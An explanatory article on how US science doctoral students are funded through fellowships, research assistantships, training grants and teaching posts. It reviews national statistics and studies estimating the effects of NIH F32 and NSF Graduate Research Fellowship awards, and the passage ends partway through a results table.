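# Fellowships, research assistantships and training grants as ways to fund doctoral students

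## How doctoral students are paid

Doctoral students in science and engineering normally receive free tuition and a stipend, or living allowance. In the United States, this funding comes through three main routes. A fellowship goes to a named student, who normally doesn't have to work on a particular grant in return. A research assistantship is a paid position on a professor's research grant. A training grant goes to a university programme, which selects students and gives them organised training. A student's place on the programme is called a traineeship. A fourth common route is the teaching assistantship, in which students help to teach undergraduates.

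The choice between these routes determines who has power over the student's time. A research assistant's adviser is usually also the principal investigator, the professor responsible for the research grant, and so is both teacher and employer. American science policymakers have argued about this for decades. In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences observed that research assistantships had become the dominant form of federal support, listed several drawbacks, and urged agencies to add training grants. A National Science Board task force, also from 1995, found the data insufficient to justify a major change in the mix of support at the National Science Foundation (NSF). *Modes of Financial Support in the Graduate Education of Science and Engineering*, by Morgan, Burrelli and Rapoport, describes both episodes. Funders of newer subjects now face the same choice, including funders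 of AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems.

### From funder to student

Most of the evidence concerns two agencies, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Together they were the main payer for 54% of the graduate students who lived chiefly on federal money in 2024, master's and doctoral students combined, by the count in NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for full-time graduate students*. (NCSES is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, NSF's statistical office.)

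The best-known fellowship is the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship. A student applies at or near the start of graduate school with a research plan, and outside reviewers judge both the plan and the applicant. NSF pays the winner's university, which passes on the stipend and keeps an allowance towards tuition. Support lasts three years, which the fellow can spread over five. The fellowship is portable, so fellows can move to a different adviser or university, and they can change their project within the fields NSF supports.

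NIH labels its awards with a letter for the family (F for fellowships, T for training grants, R for research grants) and a number for the type. The F31 is its main fellowship for doctoral students and can last up to five years. It gives the student less freedom than the NSF award, because the application names a sponsor (in practice the adviser), a project and a training plan, and the fellow needs NIH's approval to change sponsor or university. The F32 is the equivalent for postdocs, researchers who have finished a doctorate and hold a temporary training post. Studies of NIH fellowships often deal with postdocs, and their findings do not necessarily apply to doctoral students.

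A research assistantship pays the student through an investigator's grant. The standard NIH research grant, the R01, funds one project for up to five years, after which the investigator can apply to renew it. NIH pays the university, the investigator's budget includes a line for students' pay and tuition, and the investigator decides whom to hire. The student's topic has to fit the research proposed in the grant. In a good match, the same experiments serve both the grant and the thesis. *Graduate Education Funding*, from the Association of American Universities, a group of research universities, describes the advantage of this arrangement as the adviser's focused interest in the student's research and the equipment the grant supplies.

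If the match with an adviser fails, the grant stays with the investigator, and a student who leaves must find a new adviser who can also pay. In *Data-Driven by Design*, Coldren and Sachmpazidi (2026) list funding, personal relationships and lost time among the known barriers to changing adviser. In the new physics doctorate they studied, at one private US university, applicants name a preferred adviser, and the programme considers that professor's funding when deciding whom to admit. A grant can therefore affect who enters a doctorate as well as what they work on.

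Training grants fund students through a university programme rather than directly. For a T32, the main NIH type, a group of faculty applies with a plan for courses, mentoring and recruitment. NIH awards the university a set of places, normally for five years, and the programme's faculty choose who fills them. A trainee commonly holds a place for one to three years, joins a participating professor's laboratory and settles on a topic there. Trainees are obliged to take part in the programme's courses and seminars rather than to work on a professor's project. NIH normally caps a doctoral student's combined time on fellowships and traineeships at five years. As AAU notes, training grants also let a department build up a new field or recruit particular groups of students, which a funder cannot easily do by supporting individual students.

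Universities fund teaching assistantships mostly from their own budgets. The department assigns the work, such as leading discussion groups, marking exams and running laboratory sessions. This work doesn't have to relate to the thesis, so students can choose their thesis topic freely but have less time to work on it.

| | Fellowship | Research assistantship | Training grant | Teaching assistantship |
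|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main US examples | NSF Graduate Research Fellowship, NIH F31 | Posts on NIH R01 and NSF research grants | NIH T32 | Universities' own posts |
| Who selects the student | The funder, on reviewers' advice | The principal investigator | The programme's faculty | The department |
| Who chooses the topic | The student, with an adviser's agreement (F31: fixed in the application) | The investigator, within the grant's aims | Student and adviser, within the programme's field | Student and adviser |
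| Work owed | None to a particular grant | Research for the grant | Courses and training events | Teaching |
| Usual length | Three years (NSF), up to five (F31) | Year by year, while the grant lasts | One to three years | By term or academic year |
| If the student changes adviser | The money follows (F31: if NIH approves) | The new adviser must find money | The place continues if the new adviser belongs to the programme | Little changes |
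| If the award or grant ends | The student moves to an assistantship | The investigator finds another grant, or the student teaches | The student usually moves to the adviser's grant | The department finds other support |

The NSF fellowship, the F31 and the T32 are open only to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. Private funders can set their own eligibility rules, and a professor can hire a foreign student on an ordinary research grant. The federal restriction matters most in computer science, where temporary visa holders earned 61% of the doctorates awarded in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

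### How common each arrangement is

The table below gives the share of full-time doctoral students who received their largest support through each mechanism in fall 2024. These are the newest national figures, from NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*. Much of the research on these awards was done in biomedicine. Computer science is closer to the work of most AI safety students.

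| Largest support, fall 2024 | All science, engineering and health | Computer and information sciences | Biological and biomedical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship | 41.5% | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| Teaching assistantship | 23.5% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Fellowship | 15.0% | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| Traineeship | 3.5% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Self-support | 8.8% | 10.1% | 4.1% |
| Other | 7.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
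| Number of doctoral students | 274,601 | 20,604 | 58,675 |

Research assistantships are the most common main source of funding for doctoral students in both biology and computer science. Computer science students are about twice as likely as biology students to be funded mainly by teaching. Traineeships are rare in computer science, with 310 students nationwide compared with 5,728 in biology, which has nearly three-fifths of all doctoral traineeships. Findings about training grants are therefore largely about biology, and a funder who wanted to use training grants in computer science would have few existing programmes to copy. Other fields differ more from the average, with 57.4% of doctoral students in mathematics and statistics funded mainly by teaching and 56.7% of those in engineering funded mainly by research assistantships.

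Reported shares for research assistantships are often much lower, usually because they include master's students. In computer science, a research assistantship was the largest source of support for only 11.1% of all full-time graduate students, a quarter of the share among doctoral students. This is because four in five of the graduate students were studying for a master's degree, and most of those paid their own way.

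The mechanism is also separate from the source of the money. According to NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*, universities were the main source for 60.0% of doctoral students in 2024 and the federal government for 24.7%. American companies, charities and other non-federal payers were the main source for 5.6% of doctoral students overall and 4.8% in computer science, or 989 students. A private funder who paid for a hundred computer science doctorates would therefore be a noticeable addition.

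So the survey's categories are broader than the well-known programmes. NCSES's *Education, Training, and Academic R&D*, which uses 2019 data, reports that federal research grants fund nearly half of research assistantships and that fellowship money comes mainly from the universities themselves. A university fellowship may free a student from relying on a professor's grant, but the student normally cannot take it to another university. The 15.0% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how many students hold a portable award. For a sense of scale, Morgan and colleagues found in an older, narrower count that nationally competitive fellowships were the primary support for 3% of people who finished science and engineering doctorates in 1995. They counted university and NIH fellowships as traineeships, so their shares cannot be compared directly with those for 2024.

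The federal government funds doctoral students mostly through research assistantships, which are paid from project funding. Among full-time graduate students whose main source of support in 2019 was the federal government, 71% had research assistantships, 12% had fellowships and 8% had traineeships. Doctoral students made up 84% of this group.

### What "primary support" hides

All these shares are based on students' primary support. On the form for NCSES's *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering*, each university classifies its full-time students by their largest source of support that fall, counting tuition and waivers along with the stipend. A student who got 55% of her support from a professor's grant and 45% from teaching is counted only as a research assistant. If she wins a fellowship the next year, she is counted as a fellow in that year's table.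 Most doctoral students have more than one source or mechanism of support during their training and, according to NCSES, even within a single academic year.

A second survey, which people fill in as they finish the doctorate, records both their primary source of support over the whole of graduate school and every source they ever used. The results show how much a record of primary sources alone leaves out. Among computer scientists who graduated in 2024, 15.9% named teaching assistantships as their primary source (NCSES, *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*), but 77.0% had held one at some point (NCSES, *Research doctorate recipients' sources of financial support, by broad field of doctorate*). The gap is nearly as wide for fellowships and scholarships, which were the primary source for 14.9%, even with dissertation grants counted in the same category, while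 57.0% had received one at some point. In biology, the figures for fellowships are 35.2% and 72.7%. Of the computer scientists, 85.1% had been research assistants at some point, and they must include many of those whom a table of primary sources would list as fellows.

Doctoral students were already combining several kinds of support by 1995. Morgan and colleagues sorted support into seven modes and found that only 16% of that year's graduates had relied on just one. The average was 2.5, and all 127 possible combinations appeared in the data. They warned against analysing the effect of one mode alone, and argued that promoting one kind of support would probably do less for groups that already rely on many.

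Students also appear to mislabel their funding. Universities reported that 9.8% of biology doctoral students had a traineeship as their largest source of support in the fall of 2024. Only 11.7% of the biologists who graduated that year said they had ever held one. A place on a training grant lasts only part of a doctorate, so the share who ever hold one should be well above the share who hold one in any single fall. The most likely explanation is that many trainees call their place a fellowship on the survey form, though differences between the two surveys may explain part of the discrepancy. Studies that use the funder's own list of award holders avoid this error.

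Mixed support makes it hard to measure what an award does. A comparison of fellows with research assistants usually sets students who had three years of fellowship and two or three of assistantship against students with the proportions reversed, or with a university fellowship in their first year. This overlap tends to make any real difference between the arrangements look smaller than it is. Classifying each student under a single type of support for the whole doctorate also hides the effect of timing. A year free of grant work may matter more at the start, when the student is choosing an adviser, than at the end, when the thesis needs writing.

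### What the studies count

Research on these arrangements looks mainly at four outcomes.

Independence is the hardest to measure. Some researchers ask students how much say they had over their topic, or how free they felt to disagree with their adviser. Others look for later evidence, such as papers without the adviser's name or a first research grant as principal investigator. In biomedicine that grant is usually an R01, which may come a decade or more after the doctorate and depends on much besides how the student was funded.

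Completion is the share of students who earn the doctorate within a set number of years, often reported with the time they took. To measure it properly, researchers need data on everyone who entered. The national survey of new doctorates lacks this data because students who left without the degree never fill it in.

Output normally means the number of papers a student publishes over a fixed period, with first-author papers and citations counted separately. These numbers are easy to collect, but they also depend on the laboratory. A research assistant in a large group may be listed on many papers that others led, while a fellow who works alone may publish fewer papers but contribute more to each.

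The quickest measure of career outcomes is whether a graduate has a definite job or postdoc lined up when the degree is awarded, which the national survey records each year. This measure moves with the job market, so a fair comparison of funding types has to use people who graduated at the same time. Between 2023 and 2024, for example, the share of new biology doctorates with a definite employment commitment fell by 5 percentage points, according to NCSES. Longer studies follow graduates into faculty posts, and many count a faculty post as success. That measure fits fewer people than it once did. Over the past 20 years, among graduates taking US jobs other than postdocs, the share going into universities has fallen in every science and engineering field, while the share going to industry has risen.

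## Separating the effect of an award from the quality of its winners

People who win fellowships usually go on to publish more and win more grants than people who applied and lost. That alone doesn't show that fellowships help, because funders try to pick the strongest applicants, and strong applicants tend to do well whoever pays them.

The NIH's F32 fellowship for postdocs gives a sense of the problem. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, followed 27,580 people who applied for one between 1996 and 2008. By 2015, 19.2% of the winners had received an R01 or an equivalent NIH grant, compared with 8.8% of the losers. That gap of 10.4 percentage points has two parts:

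observed gap = effect of the award on winners + selection bias

To see why, call the winners' average outcome W₁ and the losers' average outcome L₀. Call W₀ the average that the winners would have reached without the award. Then:

W₁ − L₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₀ − L₀)

The equation always holds, because W₀ cancels out. W₁ − W₀ is the effect of the award on the people who received it, and W₀ − L₀ is the lead they would have had without it. For the F32, W₁ is 19.2% and L₀ is 8.8%, but nobody can observe W₀, which is how the winners would have done without the fellowship. If W₀ was 15%, the fellowship added 4.2 points and selection accounts for the other 6.2. If W₀ was 8.8%, the fellowship produced the whole gap. Researchers who study awards therefore look for a believable estimate of W₀.

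Subtracting each person's earlier record does not always remove selection bias. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares winners and rejected applicants for Russian grants in medicine and finds no extra growth in publications or citations among the winners. Adding studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small apparent benefit, which the author attributed to young scientists who already published often and whose output was still rising. If one scientist's output is rising faster than another's, the gap between them grows even if neither gets a grant, so a comparison of growth rates can also contain selection bias.

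### Three methods and their assumptions

Regression discontinuity estimates an award's effect by comparing applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. If reviewers rank ten applicants and the funder has money for four awards, the applicants ranked fourth and fifth are probably very similar, but only one of them gets the money. Across many such competitions, a sudden jump in later outcomes at the cutoff measures the award's effect. This works only if outcomes without the award would change smoothly with the score and applicants can't place themselves just above the cutoff. The design is "sharp" if the score alone decides who wins. It is "fuzzy" if crossing the cutoff only raises the chance of winning, for example because the funder sometimes skips the fourth applicant and funds the fifth.

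An instrumental variable is an outside influence on funding that affects outcomes only through funding. In a fuzzy design, the instrument is which side of the cutoff an applicant falls on. The researcher divides the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of an award. If crossing the cutoff adds 0.3 publications on average and raises the chance of an award by 30 percentage points, the estimated effect of an award is one publication, because only three in every ten people gained an award by crossing. The instrument must also shift funding by a clear margin and never cause anyone to lose an award they would otherwise have won. Under these conditions, the estimate applies to applicants whose award depended on the cutoff, and it may not hold for the highest-ranked applicants.

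Matching compares winners with non-winners who have similar recorded characteristics, such as age, field and review score. It requires overlap, meaning that both groups contain similar people. It also requires unconfoundedness, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, winning is unrelated to how well they would have done without the award. Researchers cannot test this second assumption directly, but they can check whether the award appears to affect something that happened before it, such as earlier publications. Such an "effect" is a warning sign under any of the three methods.

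The methods can also answer different questions. A funder considering adding ten awards needs to know the effect on applicants near the cutoff, while one considering closing the programme needs to know the average effect on all winners.

### Using the F32 score cutoffs

Outside reviewers score each F32 application, and until 2009 the scale ran from 100 for the best to 500 for the worst. The NIH has separate institutes for subjects such as cancer and ageing, and each one generally funds applications in order of score, starting with the best, until its money runs out.

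*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used these cutoffs to study applications from 1980 to 2000. It found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007), set out the design and included a parallel analysis of R01 grants.

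They began by working out, for each institute and year, the score at which the awards would have run out if staff had followed the ranking exactly. They subtracted that cutoff from every applicant's score, which let them combine dozens of competitions, and kept the applications within 100 points of it. They then estimated two equations:

award = γ × (better side of the cutoff) + smooth curve in the score + other characteristics

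publications = β × (award predicted by the equation above) + smooth curve in the score + other characteristics

Here γ is the jump in the chance of an award at the cutoff and β is the effect of the award. The curve is meant to account for the tendency of better-scored applicants to publish more. The other characteristics included age, degree, field, university rank, earlier publications and earlier grants.

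Jacob and Lefgren had to use a fuzzy regression discontinuity design because the cutoff did not fully determine who held a fellowship. Some 7% of applicants on the worse side still received one, while 26% on the better side didn't receive one or turned it down, sometimes for another job. After accounting for how the chance of an award varied with applicants' scores, they found that crossing the cutoff raised that chance by 34 percentage points.

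The researchers counted publications by searching a journal index for surnames and initials, which can credit people with someone else's papers. To limit such errors, they kept only applicants whose surname belonged to ten or fewer NIH applicants. The remaining false matches should be equally common on both sides of the cutoff, so they add noise without favouring the winners. The final sample had 13,462 applications.

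Unsuccessful applicants averaged 4.56 publications over five years, and on this evidence a fellowship added 0.86. The standard error was 0.41, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 1.66 publications. The familiar figure of a 20% increase could therefore be as low as 1% or as high as 36%. An ordinary regression that held the same characteristics constant gave an increase of 0.65 publications, with a standard error of 0.10. It doesn't use the cutoff to deal with hidden differences between applicants, but it is mildly reassuring that the two estimates are similar.

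The citation results are weaker. The cutoff estimate is a gain of 23 citations on a base of 200, with a standard error of 29, so the data are compatible with effects from a loss of 34 to a gain of 79. Jacob and Lefgren nevertheless wrote in the working paper's conclusion that fellowships raise publications and citations by about 20%. Their estimates support that only for publications. Winners had 39 more citations than losers in the raw data, but five more, with a standard error of seven, in an ordinary regression that controlled for score and background. Selection bias apparently accounted for most of the citation gap, whereas most of the publication gap remained after the same controls.

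Jacob and Lefgren also tested their method on papers that the applicants had published before applying. The fellowship could not have caused these, so the estimate should have been close to zero, but it was 0.50, with a standard error of 0.29. A joint test of all the pre-award characteristics gave no sign of a systematic problem, but 0.50 is more than half the size of the main result, 0.86. Controlling for earlier publications, as the main analysis does, should remove much of this difference. Without controls for the applicants' backgrounds and earlier records, the main estimate rises to 1.26.

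Jacob and Lefgren applied the same test to R01 grants and found that winners had apparently published 5.5 fewer papers than comparable losers in the ten years before applying. They concluded that their cutoff estimate for R01s was probably too low.

The estimated effect of the fellowship ranged from 0.66 to 1.91 publications, depending on the shape of the curve and the width of the band around the cutoff. Every estimate was positive, but the one from the most flexible version had a standard error of 1.25 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a modest gain in publications is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of gain.

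### The case against the cutoff

Heggeness and colleagues argue that researchers should not use regression discontinuity for the F32 at all. They interviewed programme officers from four parts of the NIH, who described a second stage of selection after peer review. Staff read the whole application and the reviewers' summary, and consider the quality of the training institution and how well the proposal fits the institute's priorities. Programme officers then defend their preferred proposals in a meeting, and the director or a delegate makes the final decision.

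Because of this discretion, 12.3% of applications in NIH records from 1996 to 2008 received a decision that did not match their score. The share ranged from 6.9% to 20.9% between funding rounds. Heggeness and colleagues also object that Jacob and Lefgren calculated one cutoff per institute per year, although institutes make their decisions in separate rounds within the year.

They used matching instead. Before matching, they removed the worst-scoring 40% of applications in each round, because the NIH had not saved those scores consistently and almost none of those applicants won. They also left out seven institutes with too few applicants. Among the remaining 14,276 people, 20.4% of winners and 12.2% of losers later received an R01. Excluding people with little chance of a fellowship had by itself reduced the gap from 10.4 points to 8.2.

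The researchers next paired winners and losers with their nearest neighbours in the other group. The distance measure scales each characteristic by how much it varies, so that a year of age and a point of review score become comparable. They then repeated the pairing after coarsened exact matching, which here meant keeping only applicants with a counterpart in the same institute and fiscal year. The table shows their estimates of the fellowship's effect on the chance of a later R01, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

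| Characteristics used to find the nearest neighbour | Main sample | After coarsened exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| Review score only | 2.6 (0.8) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| Score, institute and funding round | 3.4 (1.1) | 3.2 (1.2) |
| Score and round, always within the same institute | 3.1 (1.1) | 3.3 (1.2) |
| All recorded characteristics, always within the same institute | 4.6 (0.9) | 5.1 (1.0) |

The published headline estimate, an effect of 2.6 to 4.6 points, comes from the main sample and is roughly a third to just over half of the 8.2-point gap. These shares don't divide the gap exactly between effect and selection, because the estimates are averages for all applicants and the identity concerns winners only. Even so, most of the original 10.4-point gap seems to have come from selection.

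The headline range leaves out the lowest result in the table, 1.0 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate also grows as more characteristics are added to the match. If stronger people win fellowships, it would normally shrink, because a fuller match removes more selection bias. One likely reason is that the review score becomes one item among dozens when the distance also includes age, marital status, ethnicity and degree. A winner may then be paired with someone of the same age and background but a worse score. Such gaps could be large, since even in the reduced sample the average score was 162 for winners and 194 for losers, where lower is better. The estimates of a little over 3 points, which compare people on score, institute and round, look the most sensible.

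An earlier working-paper version of the study, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, gave a range of 4.6 to 6.1 points for F32 applicants from the same years. The low end of that range, 4.6, is the highest figure in the published version's headline result. With differences like these, the choice of matching procedure matters about as much as sampling error.

A small effect can still be worth paying for. Heggeness and colleagues put the cost of an F32 at no more than $60,000 a year in 2018, or about $120,000 if a fellowship lasts two years. If a fellowship raises the chance of later holding an R01 by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, the NIH would have to fund 22 to 38 fellowships to produce one additional R01 holder, at a total cost of $2.6 million to $4.6 million.

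### Whether a fuzzy design survives staff discretion

A sharp design can't be used if one decision in eight departs from the ranking, but a fuzzy design can. Jacob and Lefgren knew that institutes funded some people out of order, so they used only the variation in awards that comes from the score. If staff funded a promising applicant who had missed the cutoff, the analysis still counted that person as having missed it. Staff opinions about individuals therefore couldn't bias the comparison. Discretion makes the jump in awards at the cutoff smaller and the estimate less precise, but a jump of 34 points is still large.

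The objection about funding rounds has a similar answer. Using one cutoff for the whole year puts some applicants on the wrong side of the cutoff for their round, which weakens the instrument. It doesn't favour stronger applicants as long as the model correctly captures how outcomes vary with the score.

Jacob and Lefgren compared applicants who scored up to 100 points from the cutoff, a wide band given that the standard deviation of scores within it was 46. Many of these applicants were not near-equals, so the result depends on how well a simple curve describes the relationship between score and later output. Narrowing the band gave an estimated effect of 1.01 publications with a standard error of 0.51, which is encouraging but imprecise.

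Another possible weakness is that Jacob and Lefgren inferred each cutoff from the awards the institute made. If staff found extra money because an outstanding applicant was next on the list, that award would move the inferred cutoff and put the applicant on the funded side of it. For R01 grants, they dropped institutes and years in which more than 10% of decisions broke the ranking. They describe no such step for fellowships, where it would have been a useful check.

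Neither problem is serious enough to justify Heggeness and colleagues' claim that the design is invalid. Their figures also cover a different period. The two sets of applicants overlap only from 1996 to 2000, so the amount of discretion in the 1980s remains unknown.

### Whether matching removes what staff saw

Discretion in choosing winners is a bigger problem for matching than for the fuzzy design. Heggeness and colleagues defend matching by arguing that F32 applicants are a fairly uniform group, whose mentors have encouraged them to apply. They also argue that any differences missing from their data were unknown to the institutes too, and so could not have affected who won.

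The researchers' own interviews count against that second argument. Staff saw the full proposal, the reviewers' written comments and the details of the training institution, and none of these is among the matched characteristics. As the researchers point out, the review score reflects some of this information, but a staff member who overrules the score is acting on something else. The researchers also mention that staff may skip an applicant in favor of people they expect to succeed. If those expectations are any better than chance, a winner will tend to be stronger than a loser with the same score, and the matched comparison will include that difference in the estimated effect of the fellowship.

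If an institute followed the ranking strictly within each round, no winner would have the same score as a loser. Exact pairs, in which the two scores match, exist mainly because staff made exceptions, so the discretion that led Heggeness and colleagues to reject the cutoff also produced many of their best matches. Where no exact pair is available, the researcher has to compare people with different scores, and the comparison then depends on how close those scores are.

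The size of the resulting bias is unknown and its direction is uncertain. Staff might make an exception for someone whose topic fits an institute's priorities, regardless of talent. That could still inflate the estimate, because a favoured topic may also attract an R01 later. An exception made to broaden the workforce could lower the estimate if the person later faced more obstacles than the unsuccessful applicant they were matched with.

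The two studies look less opposed when they measure similar things. Jacob and Lefgren estimated the chance of receiving any NIH funding six to ten years after the application. When they treated the award as good as random after holding score and background constant, which is close to what matching does, they found a gain of 4 points. Heggeness and colleagues found a gain of 4.0 to 6.3 points for NIH research project grants, the broader family that includes the R01. When Jacob and Lefgren used the cutoff as an instrument, their estimate fell almost to zero, but it was too imprecise to rule out a gain of 4 points. The cutoff evidence therefore does not settle whether the award affects later grants, and the case that it does depends on assuming that staff had little useful information beyond the score.

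### What the losers received instead

W₀ describes what the winners would have done with their next best option, rather than with no support. According to Heggeness and colleagues, unsuccessful F32 applicants typically look for a post on a mentor's research grant, a place on a training grant or money from a foundation. Some revise their application and reapply, and others leave academic research. These alternatives affect how to read the F32 results. They also raise the wider question of whether a new award merely replaces existing money.

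The gain of 0.86 publications is the benefit of a fellowship over this mixture of alternatives. Jacob and Lefgren say they can't estimate the benefit of a fellowship over no training at all, which they expect to be larger. Heggeness and colleagues call their own estimates a lower bound because some unsuccessful applicants found other support. But the estimates would be a lower bound only if the matching had removed all the upward bias from selection.

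Heggeness and colleagues suggest that fellows may benefit from developing their own proposal early, because it makes later grant applications less daunting. This is plausible, but comparing winners with losers can't measure that benefit, because the losers in both studies had also written an application. The comparison measures only the effects of what happened after the decision, including the money, the freedom to pursue the project and the prestige of having won.

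An award's prestige can also make the measured effect exceed the benefit to science as a whole. If a university hires one postdoc over another because of an F32, the winner's gain is the other person's loss. If that person was an unsuccessful applicant, L₀ falls as W₁ rises. The same applies to R01s, because their budget is limited. Conversely, Jacob and Lefgren point out that their method will understate the benefit if fellows' work helps unsuccessful applicants.

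### From postdocs to doctoral students

The identity applies to any award with more applicants than places, and researchers can use the methods to study other awards too. NIH reviewers score F31 applications in much the same way, so a researcher with access to the records could look for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff. The NSF publishes the names of its honorable mentions, who can serve as a comparison group for its fellows. Anyone using these sources would still need to know whether staff departed from the ranking and what the unsuccessful applicants did next.

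The sizes of the F32 effects are much less transferable. An F32 applicant has nearly always finished a thesis and often has several papers, and reviewers can judge both. Applicants at the start of a doctorate have grades, references and a plan. Reviewers may find it harder to tell which of them will do well, which would reduce selection bias. But researchers would have fewer characteristics to match on, so any bias that remained would be harder to remove.

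The fellowships also come at different career stages. A postdoc who can't find a suitable position may leave research, and Jacob and Lefgren think part of the F32's effect comes from keeping such people in. In their simpler model, a fellowship raised the chance of publishing anything in the next five years by 8 percentage points. In the model based on the award cutoff, the estimate was 3 points and too uncertain to establish any gain. A doctoral student who doesn't win a fellowship usually continues on an assistantship, so a doctoral award is less likely to be what keeps someone in research, though it may do more to change their choice of topic or adviser.

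Some outcomes in F32 studies don't carry over to doctoral awards. The studies can't show whether funding helps students complete a doctorate, because F32 holders already have one. Later R01s are of little use for judging doctoral awards because they come too long after the doctorate. Neither study measured how independently the fellows worked, and although an F32 is a personal award, its holder still works under a sponsor, often in the sponsor's laboratory.

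The effect of a fellowship may also depend on the field. In Jacob and Lefgren's sample, 82% of fellowship applications came from biological science departments, 9% from physical sciences and 4% from social sciences. In an ordinary regression, a fellowship was associated with 66 more citations for social scientists, 7 more for biologists and 25 fewer for physical scientists, though the figures for biologists and physical scientists could easily be due to chance. Jacob and Lefgren compared many subgroups and urged caution about the differences. They suggest that a postdoctoral fellowship may do more to draw young social scientists into research than young natural scientists, who more often take that step anyway.

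## Portable fellowships: the NSF evidence

Most of the evidence on portable funding for doctoral students comes from the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship, because researchers can compare its winners with honorable mentions, strong applicants who receive no money.

### How NSF selects and pays fellows

Students apply directly to NSF, either before graduate school or during their first year. Under NSF's (2026) rules for the 2027 competition, an application contains transcripts, a three-page personal statement, a two-page research plan and three reference letters. Panels of scientists, engineers and specialists in graduate education rate it for intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). As with the F32, these ratings don't fully determine who wins. NSF also uses "other factors" to choose the fellows and honorable mentions,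 and takes into account applicants' academic level and the spread of awards across the country.

Applicants now learn less about why they were turned down. In the 2026 competition, reviewers wrote no comments. According to NSF's *Additional FAQ*, applicants received a rating on each criterion and a band showing roughly where they ranked within their panel.

Each year, NSF pays the fellow a $37,000 stipend and gives the university $16,000 in place of tuition and fees, which comes to $159,000 over three years. If tuition costs more than $16,000, the university covers the difference. Fellows can spread the three years of funding over five, so they can take an assistantship for a year and save the rest of the award for later.

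Fellows can move to another university only after the first fellowship year. They must enrol in a degree programme that matches the field and research plan in their application, and they need NSF's approval for any major change of scope later. Each year the adviser or a programme administrator must confirm that the fellow is making satisfactory progress. A fellow who falls out with an adviser still has to find another professor willing to supervise the thesis.

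### Changes to the programme in 2025 and 2026

The number of fellowships NSF awards each year has become hard to predict. For 2025, NSF planned up to 2,300 awards. It made 1,000, then added 500 two months later (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*). In 2026 it announced awards for 2,500 of nearly 14,000 applicants, or about 18% (NSF, 2026). A further 1,470 received honorable mentions.

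| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition | 2027 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards NSF expected to make | Up to 2,300 | No figure given | 1,500 |
| Awards NSF made | 1,500 | 2,500 | Decisions due in April 2027 |
| Graduate students who could apply | First and second years | First years only | First years only |
| Main subjects removed | None | Clinical psychology | STEM education, several social sciences |

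The 2027 figure matches the president's budget request and could change when Congress sets the budget. The 2026 request would have paid for about 800 awards, but NSF made more than three times as many. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal research grants, links the 2025 drop to forward funding, in which an agency pays for a whole award at the start. Under this approach, a new fellowship takes $159,000 from that year's budget instead of $53,000. Grant Witness also notes that the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act set a target of more than 3,000 new fellows a year by 2026.

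NSF (2025) excluded second-year students from the 2026 competition, presenting the change as a return to the programme's original purpose of reaching people at the start of their training. *Measuring the Impact of the NSF GRFP in Engineering* (2026) points out that second-year applicants could use the fellowship to continue projects in research groups they had already joined. Winners who apply as undergraduates or first-year students are more likely to be still choosing an adviser, when portable money can still influence that choice.

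For 2027, NSF removed STEM education as a field and cut several other subjects. Economics, sociology and psychology are still listed, but political science is not. The American Political Science Association and other societies objected to the cuts in a joint statement (APSA, 2026). Artificial intelligence is now a listed subfield in all ten eligible fields, including psychology and the social sciences. Students may propose research that informs science policy, but NSF won't fund work intended to bring about a particular policy.

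Eos reported in *Graduate Students’ NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being “Returned Without Review”* that NSF rejected at least dozens of applications without review in the 2026 competition, even though the applicants had chosen fields listed as eligible. The proposed topics included neuroscience, physiology and ecology. NSF says that it returns hundreds of ineligible applications every year and that several programme officers checked each application it rejected because of the proposed research.

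The mix of winners across fields has changed too. *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF's 2025 GRFP Awards* compares the 2025 awards with earlier years, when the number of winners in a field mostly followed the number of applicants. In the second batch of 2025 awards, NSF chose nobody from the life sciences, the field with the most applications. Scientific American (2026) counts slightly more 2026 awards than NSF does. By its count, biology's share recovered from 14% to 19% in 2026, still below its usual 21% to 27%. Engineering's share rose from 27% to 35%.

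The 2026 awards included 103 listed under AI or machine learning, up 17% on the year before. The whole programme grew much faster, so their share fell from about 6% to 4%. Many more fellows may use these methods in other fields, so the count doesn't measure how much AI research NSF supports.

### Comparing fellows with honorable mentions

The fullest study of the fellowship's effects is *Training across the academy*, by Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021). They began with everyone who won a fellowship or an honorable mention between 1995 and 2005, and removed people with common surnames or incomplete records. For each fellow, they looked for up to two people with honorable mentions from the same competition or one close to it. These people had to be of the same gender as the fellow, in the same field at the same graduate school, and from a similar type of undergraduate college.

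The researchers searched thesis databases, publication records and personal web pages to find out what happened to each student. They then matched the students a second time, on characteristics that included the adviser's gender and whether the student had published before applying. After removing a few extreme cases, they had 3,678 people (1,836 fellows and 1,842 honorable mentions). They followed each person's publications from five years before the application to ten years after it.

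This comparison suits doctoral awards better than a comparison with students in general, because NSF had judged everyone in it to be strong. Graddy-Reed and colleagues also argue that panels are less certain about doctoral applicants than about established scientists, which should reduce selection bias.

### Completion and first jobs

The table gives the simple averages for each group, then the estimated effect of the award after controlling for the student's background and graduate programme.

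| Outcome | Fellows | Honorable mentions | Estimated effect in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a doctorate | 87% | 82% | +2.5 (0.9) |
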